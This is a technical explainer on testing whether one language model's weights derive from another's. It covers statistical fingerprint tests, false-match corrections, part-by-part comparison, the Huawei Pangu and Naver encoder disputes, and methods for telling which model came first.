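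r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units, and d is the distance between the two positions in a pair. If five units match in order except that the last two are swapped, then r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For independent models every pairing is equally likely, so a standard formula converts r into a p-value without any shuffled copies.

The software does this for every layer and combines the results with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

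Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs were related and 141 were independent. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the software to represent. The table gives some of the results for the version of the test that compares weights.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Related? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
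| LLaMA-7B | No | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The weight test linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. It also linked miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Comparing outputs did not work as well, because it put Code Llama further from Llama 2, its own base, than the unrelated LLaMA-7B and Amber were.

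To check more strictly for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset with the same method, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points during training, so similar training alone did not cause a match. The last point came after 18 billion tokens, which is early in the training of a modern language model.

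The exact p-value depends on two assumptions. The starting values must not favour any hidden unit's position, and the training algorithm must not treat hidden units differently because of their positions, as it would if each had its own learning rate. Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions, so a developer who knows that its own model meets them can test another developer's model without having to trust that developer. The models must also have the same architecture.

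A high p-value is much less informative than a low one. A model that has been fine-tuned and then had its hidden units shuffled will get a high p-value, just as an independently trained model would. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases. In most recent language models, two separate matrices feed each hidden unit, and reordering the units requires reordering both matrices in the same way. The test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

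This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved as a p-value should on the 141 independent pairs, with results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. It still detected the link between Vicuna and Llama 2 after the team retrained any one of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward layers from random values. It also works on models with different architectures, and an auditor can apply it to one part at a time. Neither test can distinguish a parent and its derivative from a pair of derivatives of the same base.

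### Similar models without shared weights

Training data can make models behave alike even if they share no weights. *TokenPrint*, by Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), measures how large this effect is. The method gives two models the same 250 prompts and uses a layer near the end of each model to list the 20 tokens it ranks as most likely to come next. It then divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list.

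Some words are common everywhere, so even unrelated lists overlap. To measure this background overlap, Wu and colleagues also compared one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, and subtracted the result. They tested 32 models from nine families whose relationships were already documented.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After subtracting the background |
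|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a known base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data scored at least as high as models that shared weights. The top two rows contain just three pairs each, but models that other organizations had trained on the same data also scored far above unrelated ones. Scores in the different groups overlap, so Wu and colleagues give no threshold for judging a single pair. They recommend using the method to narrow a list of candidates. In tests on five distilled models, it ranked the true base first among 33 candidates once and second four times.

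More data does not eliminate false matches. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure how often two models predict the same next token. Their test identifies a model as the parent only if the suspect's predictions match that model's significantly more often than they match those of any other model in the comparison. On the larger of their two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test detects small similarities that are real but have causes other than descent.

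Weight tests like the one by Zhu and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their null hypothesis concerns only the random starting values. Some weight fingerprints lack this protection, as the argument over a Huawei model showed.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks, called experts. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The suspected method was upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continues training it.

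*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) introduced PDF. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of attention matrix, averaging 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found closely matching curves for several known derivatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its smaller models. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had similar curves too.

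Zhang (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, reported that Huawei's published code files also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This could explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code, not shared weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy remained available.

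The 0.927 score stood out among the twelve models Yoon and colleagues compared, but those models form only 66 pairs, many from the same few families. Later tests found that unrelated models can score much higher than this sample suggested. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, for example, score 0.956. For the feed-forward layers, Yoon and colleagues gave only one pair of models as a contrast.

Part of their argument was also circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues took the match with Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives training on that scale. This assumes that Pangu came from Qwen.

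Their evidence justified a closer look at Pangu but did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. A more useful next step would be to compare the two models' attention weights using a method that gives unrelated models scores near 0. Later fingerprinting papers have not settled whether Huawei copied Qwen.

*modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool designed partly in response to this dispute. The tool reports every score alongside the scores of unrelated pairs in its database. If it finds a match, it reports that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from a named model, without an accusation of copying.

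### False alarms when searching a registry

Even a reliable fingerprint will produce false matches if an auditor uses it often enough. Suppose that it wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs, and the auditor compares a new model with 150 known base models, about as many as Cisco's database holds. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 0.14

So about one search in seven would produce a false match, even though each comparison is 99.9% reliable.

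| Unrelated entries searched | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 150 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | practically certain | 3,000 |

Comparing tensors separately increases the number of false matches. If each of the 150 models has 300 tensors and the auditor compares each tensor with its counterpart in the new model, the 45,000 comparisons produce about 45 false matches.

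The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk of a false match by the number of comparisons. To keep that risk below 5% over 150 comparisons, the auditor accepts only p-values at or below 0.05/150, or about 0.00033. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Nikolić and colleagues use, is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/150, the second with 0.05/149 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Neither method assumes that the errors are independent, which is useful because registries contain many closely related models.

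The auditor has to correct for every entry searched. If a quick fingerprint reduces 3 million entries to 20 candidates and a slower test examines those 20, the significance threshold should be divided by 3 million rather than 20. The candidates were chosen because they looked similar, and the slower test may respond to the same coincidence. A threshold of 0.05 then becomes about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test would need around 60 million copies to produce a p-value that low, but their faster version easily does so for ordinary derivatives.

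Most fingerprints give a score rather than a p-value. An auditor can estimate the p-value by counting how many unrelated pairs score at least as high, using the same formula as for shuffled copies. For example, a score that beat all 90 unrelated pairs in Zeng's test of AWM would have a p-value of 1/91, or about 0.011. This is good evidence if the auditor suspected one particular parent from the start, but far too weak for a search through 150 models. To reach the 0.00033 needed for that search, the auditor would need 2,999 unrelated pairs, all with lower scores.

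Software by Nikolić and colleagues finds the model most similar to the suspect among the candidate parents and a set of control models. If that model is a control, the search ends without a match. Otherwise, the software tests whether the suspect is significantly closer to that candidate than to each of the other models, and corrects for the number of tests. The nearest model alone is not safe evidence of a match, because every search has one. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from their list of candidates, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases.

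### Building a control set

A control set consists of models the auditor knows are unrelated to the suspected parent. These models should otherwise resemble the parent, including in architecture, size, number of layers and type of training data. If they are too different, ordinary similarities between models of the same kind will look suspicious. For example, a general language model is a poor control for a programming model. The auditor also has to compare the same kinds of tensor, because the normalization weights of unrelated models have a very different background level of similarity from their attention matrices.

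Nikolić and colleagues tested how much the choice of controls matters. With full sets of 10 or 57 controls, 90–95% of the matches were correct. With only four controls picked at random, that share fell to 55% on the benchmark of general-purpose models and to less than 10% on the other benchmark, which included medical and programming models. They compared outputs, so the exact figures do not apply to weight comparisons, but an unsuitable control set can mislead an auditor in the same way.

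The control set should exclude relatives of the suspected parent, because they raise the apparent background similarity and can hide a genuine match. Since uploaders often leave out a model's parent, the auditor should prefer controls with published training records and check them against each other for exact matches. The best controls are pairs like the two that Zhu and colleagues trained, in which the models differ only in their starting values and data order, but they are expensive to make.

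Changing a method's details can change the scores it gives unrelated models, so an auditor should not reuse a threshold from a similar method. AWM's corrected form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) made no false matches, but *FNF* (2026), which introduces a fingerprint based on how a model functions, reports that CKA gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models.

The set also has to be large. If a method makes no mistakes on n independent pairs, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 90 pairs this is 3.3%, and at that rate a search of 150 models would produce about five false matches. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a mistake.

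Counting pairs can exaggerate the evidence. The 21 models in Zhu and colleagues' main test descend from only about six base models, which can form about 15 pairs. Most of the 141 independent pairs therefore repeat the same few comparisons with different fine-tuned versions. This repetition matters more for a fingerprint whose threshold comes entirely from observed scores than for their exact test, whose p-values follow from its assumptions.

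An auditor also needs known derivatives, including quantized, merged and heavily retrained ones, to measure how many real matches a threshold would miss. The auditor should fix the threshold before looking at the suspect's score, and then test it on models that weren't used to choose it.

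## Finding which part of a model was reused

A fingerprint of a whole model gives a single score, which can hide a small borrowed part. Suppose that two companies sell models with the same architecture, each a language model with an image encoder attached. They trained their language models separately, but the second company copied the first one's encoder and fine-tuned it lightly, which left a cosine similarity of 0.99. The encoder holds 2% of the weights. If the weights in both parts are about the same size, the similarity of the whole models is the average for the two parts, weighted by their share of the parameters:

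0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0 ≈ 0.02

The 256-bit SimHash codes of the two whole models would differ in about 126 bits, close to the 128 expected for unrelated models, so comparing them would not reveal the copied encoder. If the auditor hashed the encoders separately, their codes would differ in only about 12 bits.

The opposite mistake is to treat a mostly new model as a copy. Suppose an auditor tests 50 parts of equal size and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. One part, a copied encoder, has a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the other 49 have p-values of 0.5. The combined p-value is below 10⁻⁵⁰. This correctly shows that at least one part is not independent, but an auditor who reports only this number will make a model that is 98% new look like a copy. Fingerprints that use only a few tensors have the same weakness. If a developer reuses only an embedding table, a fingerprint computed from embeddings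 will match as strongly as it would for a full copy.

### Comparing models part by part

Localized testing produces a separate result for each part of a model. The auditor uses tensor names and shapes to divide both models into components, then compares tensor hashes to find exact matches. The auditor compares each remaining part with every part of the same kind in the other model, because a developer may have removed, repeated or reordered layers, and a copy of layer 5 may now be in a different position.

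Comparing every layer of a 28-layer suspect with every layer of a 32-layer possible parent takes 28 × 32 = 896 comparisons. The results form a table with a row for each suspect layer and a column for each parent layer. If the developer copied every layer in order, the matches lie along the diagonal. If the developer removed some layers, the matches skip those layers' columns, and if the developer repeated a layer, two rows match the same column. Software that allows each layer only one partner would miss the second copy, so keeping every pair that passes the threshold is safer.

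Hidden units are harder to compare when the models have different widths. Each feed-forward layer has 14,336 hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.2 3B. The units also receive vectors of different lengths, so the software cannot compare their weights entry by entry. It can instead run the same text through both models and record each unit's value at every token. Every unit then has a list with one value per token, whatever the width of its model. If the two models use different tokenizers, the software also has to align the tokens.

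### The localized independence test

Zhu and colleagues built their localized test around the type of feed-forward layer that most recent language models use:

output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

Here x is the vector entering the layer, G and U are two matrices with one row for each hidden unit, σ is a function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix D turns the result back into a vector of the original length. The test relies on a constraint: a developer who reorders the hidden units has to reorder the rows of G and U in the same way.

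To compare a layer in one model with a layer in another, the software:

1. runs the same passages through both models and collects the vectors X that enter each layer;
2. computes GX for both layers, which gives one row per hidden unit and one column per token, and adds rows of zeros to the narrower layer if the widths differ;
3. calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of rows and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total;
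4. repeats the pairing with UX in place of GX;
5. computes Spearman's rank correlation, r, between the two pairings.

Suppose each layer has four units, and the G outputs pair the first layer's units with units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of the second. If the U outputs give the same pairing, r = 1. If they give 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the squared differences add up to 10, and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

For h hidden units, the software converts r into a p-value by computing

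t = r × √((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

and looking up t in Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. With 14,336 units, a correlation of only 0.031 gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. The test can therefore detect very weak agreement, including any that has a cause other than shared weights.

Shuffling the units gives exact p-values in the whole-model test but not in the localized test, where it changes both pairings together and leaves r the same. It therefore cannot show how much agreement to expect by chance. This matters because two independent models might each have a unit that reacts strongly to punctuation through both G and U. Both pairings could then link these units even though the models share no weights.

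Such agreement seems to be rare in practice. The test worked well on 141 independent pairs, but all of those models had the same architecture, so the result does not establish the false alarm rate for models of different widths. The added rows of zeros could cause errors because they are interchangeable. If the software always assigns them in the same order, the two pairings may agree for that reason alone.

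Zhu and colleagues also applied this test to the two models they had trained from different starting values. The p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens of training. In a set of four tests, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about a tenth of the time. But the values fell each time, and a longer training run would be needed to rule out a trend.

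The localized test can also detect a layer trained to imitate another, even if none of its weights were copied. In the retraining experiment on Vicuna, Zhu and colleagues replaced a feed-forward layer with a new one twice as wide. They started it from random values and trained it to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The new layer still matched the corresponding layer of Llama 2, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

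The same effect allows layers of a different design to be tested. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have no matrix G, so for each model Zhu and colleagues trained a stand-in of the required type to imitate one of these layers, then compared the stand-ins. The p-values were between 10⁻⁷⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁰ for three relatives of GPT-2, and 0.36, 0.48 and 0.77 for three independent pairs.

### Shared parts in released models

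Zhu and colleagues used the test to work out which layers Meta had probably kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. They compared each feed-forward layer of the smaller models with each one in the 8B model and counted p-values below 10⁻⁴ as matches. For the 3B model's 896 pairs, this threshold should produce about 0.09 false matches on average if the p-values are accurate.

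The pairings also showed which hidden units Meta had kept. In the first layer of the 3B model, the 8,192 units matched units spread throughout the 14,336 in the larger model. If Meta had cut off the end of each matrix, only the first 8,192 would have matched. Zhu and colleagues also found matching layers in Sheared LLaMA, a pair of small models pruned from Llama 2, and in Minitron, a shortened version of Llama 3.1.

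StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines ordinary attention with another type of layer, and only some of its parts come from Mistral-7B. The version of the test that compares weights directly, one matrix at a time, gave small p-values for the embedding table and some of the attention matrices, which suggests that the two models share them. A single score for the whole model could not have separated these parts from the new ones.

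### Naver's image encoder

In January 2026, a few days after the Solar Open accusation, a similar dispute broke out over HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, another model in the same South Korean government project. The internet company Naver had released the model as open source on December 29 (NAVER, 2025). Unlike in the Solar Open case, the match was real, but it concerned only one component.

Someone in the developer community compared the image encoder in Naver's model with the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found a cosine similarity of 0.9951 and a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9898, according to *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026). Lee does not name the analyst or explain which tensors the comparison covered. The correlation was high too, unlike in the Solar Open case, so a shared mean could not explain the match.

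Naver confirmed that it had used the encoder. It called this a strategic choice that made the model compatible with other technology and the whole system more efficient, and said it had already disclosed the decision in a technical report (KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*). The company said it had developed the core language model entirely by itself. It also argued that reusing encoders is normal, since Alibaba had built Qwen-Audio on OpenAI's speech recognition technology (세계일보's *프롬 스크래치 논란…네이버 "전략적 채택 사항"*).

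The disclosure was less clear than Naver suggested. In its technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver describes adopting the "architecture from Qwen2.5-VL" for the image encoder. This leaves open whether Naver also used the weights, so an auditor would still have needed to compare them.

On January 15, the Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated Naver from the project because of the encoder. The project required developers to train their models from newly initialized weights. A ministry official said that using an outside encoder was common, but that the problem was Naver's use of the weights "in a frozen state", according to the translated briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

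This conflicts with the technical report, which describes training the encoder along with the rest of the model so that it would learn Korean text, landmarks and culture. The similarity figures fit the report better, because if the weights had stayed frozen, both figures would be exactly 1 and the tensor hashes would match. A change unrelated to the original weights and about a seventh their size would produce a correlation of 0.99. This is only a rough check, because the analyst may have compared Naver's encoder with a different Qwen release from the one Naver started with.

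People also disagreed about how much of the model the encoder made up. 아시아경제's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* puts it at about 12% of the parameters. This looks too high for the 32B model, since Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder has roughly 0.7 billion parameters, or about 2% of the total. An auditor who scored only the whole model could easily have missed a component that small. The auditor would also have to test the language model separately, because the encoder match isn't evidence of where the language model came from.

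ZDNet Korea's *네이버, 중국 AI 모델 걷어낸다…독자 비전 인코더 개발* (2026) reported in April that Naver had finished its own image encoder in early March and planned to use it across its later models. The company had not decided whether to replace the encoder in the 32B model it had already released. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes the new encoder, which has about 637 million parameters. Naver trained it from random starting values and used it in HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B. An auditor therefore can't assume two HyperCLOVA X models have the same encoder.

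### Stacked layers and merged models

Some developers make a model larger by repeating its layers. Upstage built an earlier model, SOLAR-10.7B, from two copies of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. It dropped the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, stacked the rest to get 48 layers, and continued training. Layers 25 to 48 therefore started as copies of Mistral's layers 9 to 32. Comparing only layers in the same position would miss the matches in this second half. A table comparing every SOLAR layer with every Mistral layer should show two lines of matches, one for each copy.

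*FNF*, published in early 2026, tests whether a fingerprint can recognize such models. The method runs the same ten passages through both models and, in each model, finds 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. It records how each group's average activity changes from token to token. It then correlates each group's activity in one model with each group's activity in the other and takes the highest correlation as the score. Because the method compares activity over the same text, the models can have different widths and numbers of layers.

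The table below gives the scores for FNF and for centred kernel alignment (CKA), the older measure the paper compares it with. A member of the public made Mistral-11B by stacking Mistral-7B's layers.

| Models compared | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and four versions with half the parameters removed | 0.50–0.95 | 0.28–1.00 |
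| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Six unrelated pairs | 0.17–0.38 | 0.37–0.91 |

FNF scored both stacked models above all six unrelated pairs, while CKA gave SOLAR-10.7B a lower score than any of them. But FNF's score for SOLAR is no higher than its score for two generations of Qwen, which have different widths and were probably trained separately. A score of 0.57 may therefore reflect stacked layers or a general similarity between one developer's models. FNF also gives only one score per pair of models, so it doesn't show which layers a developer repeated. If the developer did not train the model after stacking, exact tensor hashes would immediately identify the repeated layers.

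An auditor examining a merged model may need to find several parents. *FNF* includes one such test on EvoLLM-JP-7B, a weighted combination of three models. The parents scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.84. These scores are high, but all three parents are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. The test did not include a Mistral derivative from outside the merge, which might have scored just as high.

If the common base is known, the auditor can subtract it and compare only the changes. For example, two developers might fine-tune the same base, each changing the weights by a tenth of their size in unrelated directions, and a third developer might average the two models.

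| Model compared with the merged model | Cosine similarity of the weights | Cosine similarity after subtracting the base |
|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| Another derivative of the same base | 0.993 | 0 |

Subtracting the base model's weights makes the parents much easier to tell apart from other relatives. Real cases will be less clear, because models fine-tuned on similar data may have changed in similar ways, and some merging methods discard small changes. An auditor would need to test the method on known merges before relying on it. If a developer took whole layers from different parents instead of averaging the parents' weights, the auditor can test each layer separately.

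### Components with less evidence

The best evidence for localized testing comes from the feed-forward layers of language models, while research on image models has concentrated on whole networks. An early example, *Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024), tried to identify the model that an image network had been fine-tuned from. One method compared the networks' internal representations, allowing for the approximate effect of fine-tuning. Another trained a neural network to recognize the parent. Both chose from a list of candidate parents, which is easier than finding one borrowed part in an otherwise new model.

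The Naver case shows that a simple comparison can identify a reused image encoder when nobody has disguised it. But one confirmed match is not enough to estimate the false alarm rate, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor *FNF* tested image or audio encoders. The ministry said that Naver had also reused weights for its audio encoder, but the press reported similarity figures only for the image encoder.

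Adapters need a different comparison. Only the product of a LoRA adapter's two matrices, BA, affects the model. For any invertible matrix R of the right size:

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

A developer can therefore change both matrices completely without changing what the adapter does. An auditor should compare the products of the two matrices, but would still need to measure how similar these products are for unrelated adapters, especially adapters trained on the same base model for the same task.

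Mixture-of-experts models can also mislead a localized test. A developer who upcycles an ordinary model into one may start every expert as a copy of the same feed-forward layer, so dozens of experts could match one layer in the parent. These matches are not independent evidence, because they all come from copying the same layer. An ordinary model has no router, the component that decides which experts process each token. The developer has to train the router from new starting values, so it should match nothing in the parent even when every expert does.

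## Working out which model came first

Similarity scores don't show which of two models came first. The cosine similarity between two models is the same in either direction, and so is the number of bits in which their hashes differ. So when an unfamiliar model matches one in a test record, it may be the tested model's child, its parent, or a sibling (another child of the same parent).

Suppose a developer trains a base model, fine-tunes it to refuse dangerous requests, and submits only the fine-tuned version for testing. If a company then builds its product on the base model, the product's weights will closely match the tested ones, but the company's model never had the refusal training. A model built from the tested version would have started with that training, although later training may have weakened its effect. Upload dates don't reliably show which model came first, because a developer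 can publish a base model after its derivative.

### A third model as a witness

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third checkpoint from the same family, which they call a witness, to work out which of two models came first. The idea is that separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in unrelated directions, so any two children lie in different directions from their parent, while the parent and the other children all lie in roughly the same direction from any one child.

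To measure this, the software treats one model, A, as the anchor and compares the direction from A to B with the direction from A to the witness W:

overlap(A; B, W) = (B − A) · (W − A) / (‖B − A‖ × ‖W − A‖)

The letters stand for the models' weights, and the bars for the length of a vector. The result is the cosine of the angle at A in the triangle that the three models form. The software then repeats the calculation with B as the anchor, and predicts that the anchor with the lower overlap is the parent.

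For example, suppose a model has only two weights. The parent is (0, 0), the child is (1, 0) and the witness, another child, is (0, 1). With the parent as the anchor, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the overlap is 0. With the child as the anchor, the directions are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the overlap is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

In a real model, the software calculates the overlap for each weight matrix, averages the results for matrices of the same kind, and then averages over the kinds. It leaves out the embedding table, the output layer and the normalization weights. Another version of the score uses only the 16 strongest directions of each difference, found by singular value decomposition (SVD), and measures how closely the two sets coincide.

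### When the parent has the lower overlap

Li and colleagues prove exactly when the cosine version gives the right answer. Let u be the change from the parent to the child, and v the change from the parent to the witness. Their alignment, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between u and v, and λ is the length of u divided by the length of v. With the parent as the anchor, the overlap is simply ρ. With the child as the anchor, the parent lies in the direction −u and the witness in the direction v − u, which gives:

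overlap at the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

Unless u and v lie on a single line, the parent has the lower overlap if and only if:

ρ < λ/2

If the two changes are equally large (λ = 1) and have an alignment of 0.05, the condition holds because 0.05 is less than 0.5. The overlap is 0.05 at the parent and 0.95/√1.9 ≈ 0.69 at the child.

The candidate with the lower overlap is always closer to the witness, because wider angles in a triangle are opposite longer sides. In the example, if each change has length 1, the witness is 1 unit from the parent and √1.9, or 1.38, from the child. Averaging over many matrices can make the method differ slightly from just comparing distances.

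The rule fails if the witness changed in nearly the same direction as the child, or if the child changed very little compared with the witness. The table applies the formula to the worked example and to two of the failures that Li and colleagues list.

| Child and witness | ρ | λ | Overlap at the parent | Overlap at the child | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.69 | Yes |
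| Two versions of Gemma 3 from the institute INSAIT | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 | No |
| GPT-2 tuned on news, with a Malayalam GPT-2 as witness | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | No |

The Malayalam model's change was 97 times as large as the news model's, so even a slight alignment was enough to reverse the answer. Some children had changed far less than the news model. One witness's change was more than 100,000 times as large as that of a fine-tuned version of SmolLM2, a small language model.

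A witness that descends from the child is a more serious problem. If the witness is made by fine-tuning the child again, with a new change w unrelated to u, then v = u + w. The alignment ρ then equals λ, so the condition can never hold. The witness is closer to the child than to the parent, and the software labels the child as the parent.

This could easily happen with the company that used the raw base model. Most public derivatives of a popular family may come from its fine-tuned chat version rather than from the base. If the auditor uses those derivatives as witnesses, the tested chat version will look like the parent and the untested base model like its child. Averaging over more of them doesn't help. The auditor needs a witness from another branch of the family, such as a model that a different developer fine-tuned directly from the base. A merged model's contributors are also bad witnesses,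 because averaging the weights moves the merged model towards them.

### Results on 176 language models

Li and colleagues tested the method on 16 families of language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to models with 8 billion. Each family had one base model and 7 to 14 derivatives, which made 176 checkpoints in all. The evaluation took about eight hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics card.

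The method depends on unrelated directions, which were easy to find. The median alignment between two children's changes was 0.0006. The overlap averaged 0.02 with the parent as the anchor and 0.55 with the child as the anchor.

With a single witness, the cosine version correctly identified the parent in 1,469 of 1,542 parent–child decisions (95.3%). It was more accurate for ordinary fine-tuning (96.2%) than for reinforcement learning and similar methods that train on preferences (91.4%). Averaging over every available witness raised its accuracy to 99.4%, and the SVD version got every pair right with the same averaging.

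To find the base model of a family, the software uses each checkpoint as the anchor for every pair of the others and picks the one with the lowest average overlap. The SVD version found the right base in all 16 families and the cosine version in 15. "Base" here means only the earliest model in the collection, and one of the 16 bases, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is a fine-tuned version of another Llama model.

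Two earlier methods try to determine which model came first without using a witness. Neural Phylogeny, by Yu and Wang, includes a simple rule that the model with the smaller parameter norm (the length of its whole weight vector) is the parent. MoTHer, by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, uses kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails described earlier, on the assumption that the share of extreme weights moves steadily in one direction as training continues. Li and colleagues ran both on the same models.

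| Method | Base found in language model families | Direction, language models | Direction, vision-language models | Direction, diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, cosine | 15 of 16 | 95.3% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Witness Overlap, SVD | 16 of 16 | 93.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Neural Phylogeny, norm | 3 of 16 | 76.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MoTHer, kurtosis | 3 of 16 | 74.4% | 68.8% | 70.0% |

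Guessing would get half the directions right, so the norm carried no useful information outside language models. Both older cues did much worse at finding the base than at orienting a pair, partly because the base has to rank ahead of every one of its derivatives, and a single child with a smaller norm is enough to give the wrong answer. The comparison is not entirely even, because Witness Overlap uses an extra model and Li and colleagues left out Neural Phylogeny's trained detector, which needs examples with known lineages. The vision-language and diffusion tests were also small, with 16 and 20 checkpoints. Still, an auditor with a suitable witness has little reason to rely on either older cue.

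The labels used to score these tests come from Hugging Face model cards and repository descriptions, and some of the failures suggest that the labels are incomplete. Three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B from different accounts had pairwise alignments of at least 0.9999. Separate training runs from the declared base would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so these models probably share an undeclared later ancestor, or one is a copy of another. The labels also list OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT and OpenThinker-Agent-v1 as two children of Qwen3-8B, but their names suggest that the developer made the second from the first.

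### Telling a parent from a sibling

The rule for choosing a parent applies only when one of the two models is the parent of the other. If they are siblings, the software will still label one of them the parent. An auditor who doesn't know how the models are related therefore has to first determine whether they are parent and child.

The same overlaps provide some evidence of which model came first. If the tested model, the suspect and the witness are three children of one parent, with equally large changes and the same alignment between every pair, they form a triangle with equal sides, so the overlap is 0.5 at every corner. A parent and child would give one low overlap and one high one, like the 0.05 and 0.69 in the worked example. The software classifies the models as siblings if the lower of the two overlaps is above a threshold.

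Telling parent–child pairs from siblings worked less well than finding the direction. Li and colleagues set the threshold on 15 families and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every family. The cosine version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on parent–child pairs and on siblings) of 82.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The SVD version reached only 68.6%. The true figures could be somewhat different, since some pairs labelled as siblings may be parent and child. But an error rate of about one in six is too high for an auditor to conclude from this test alone that one model descends from the other.

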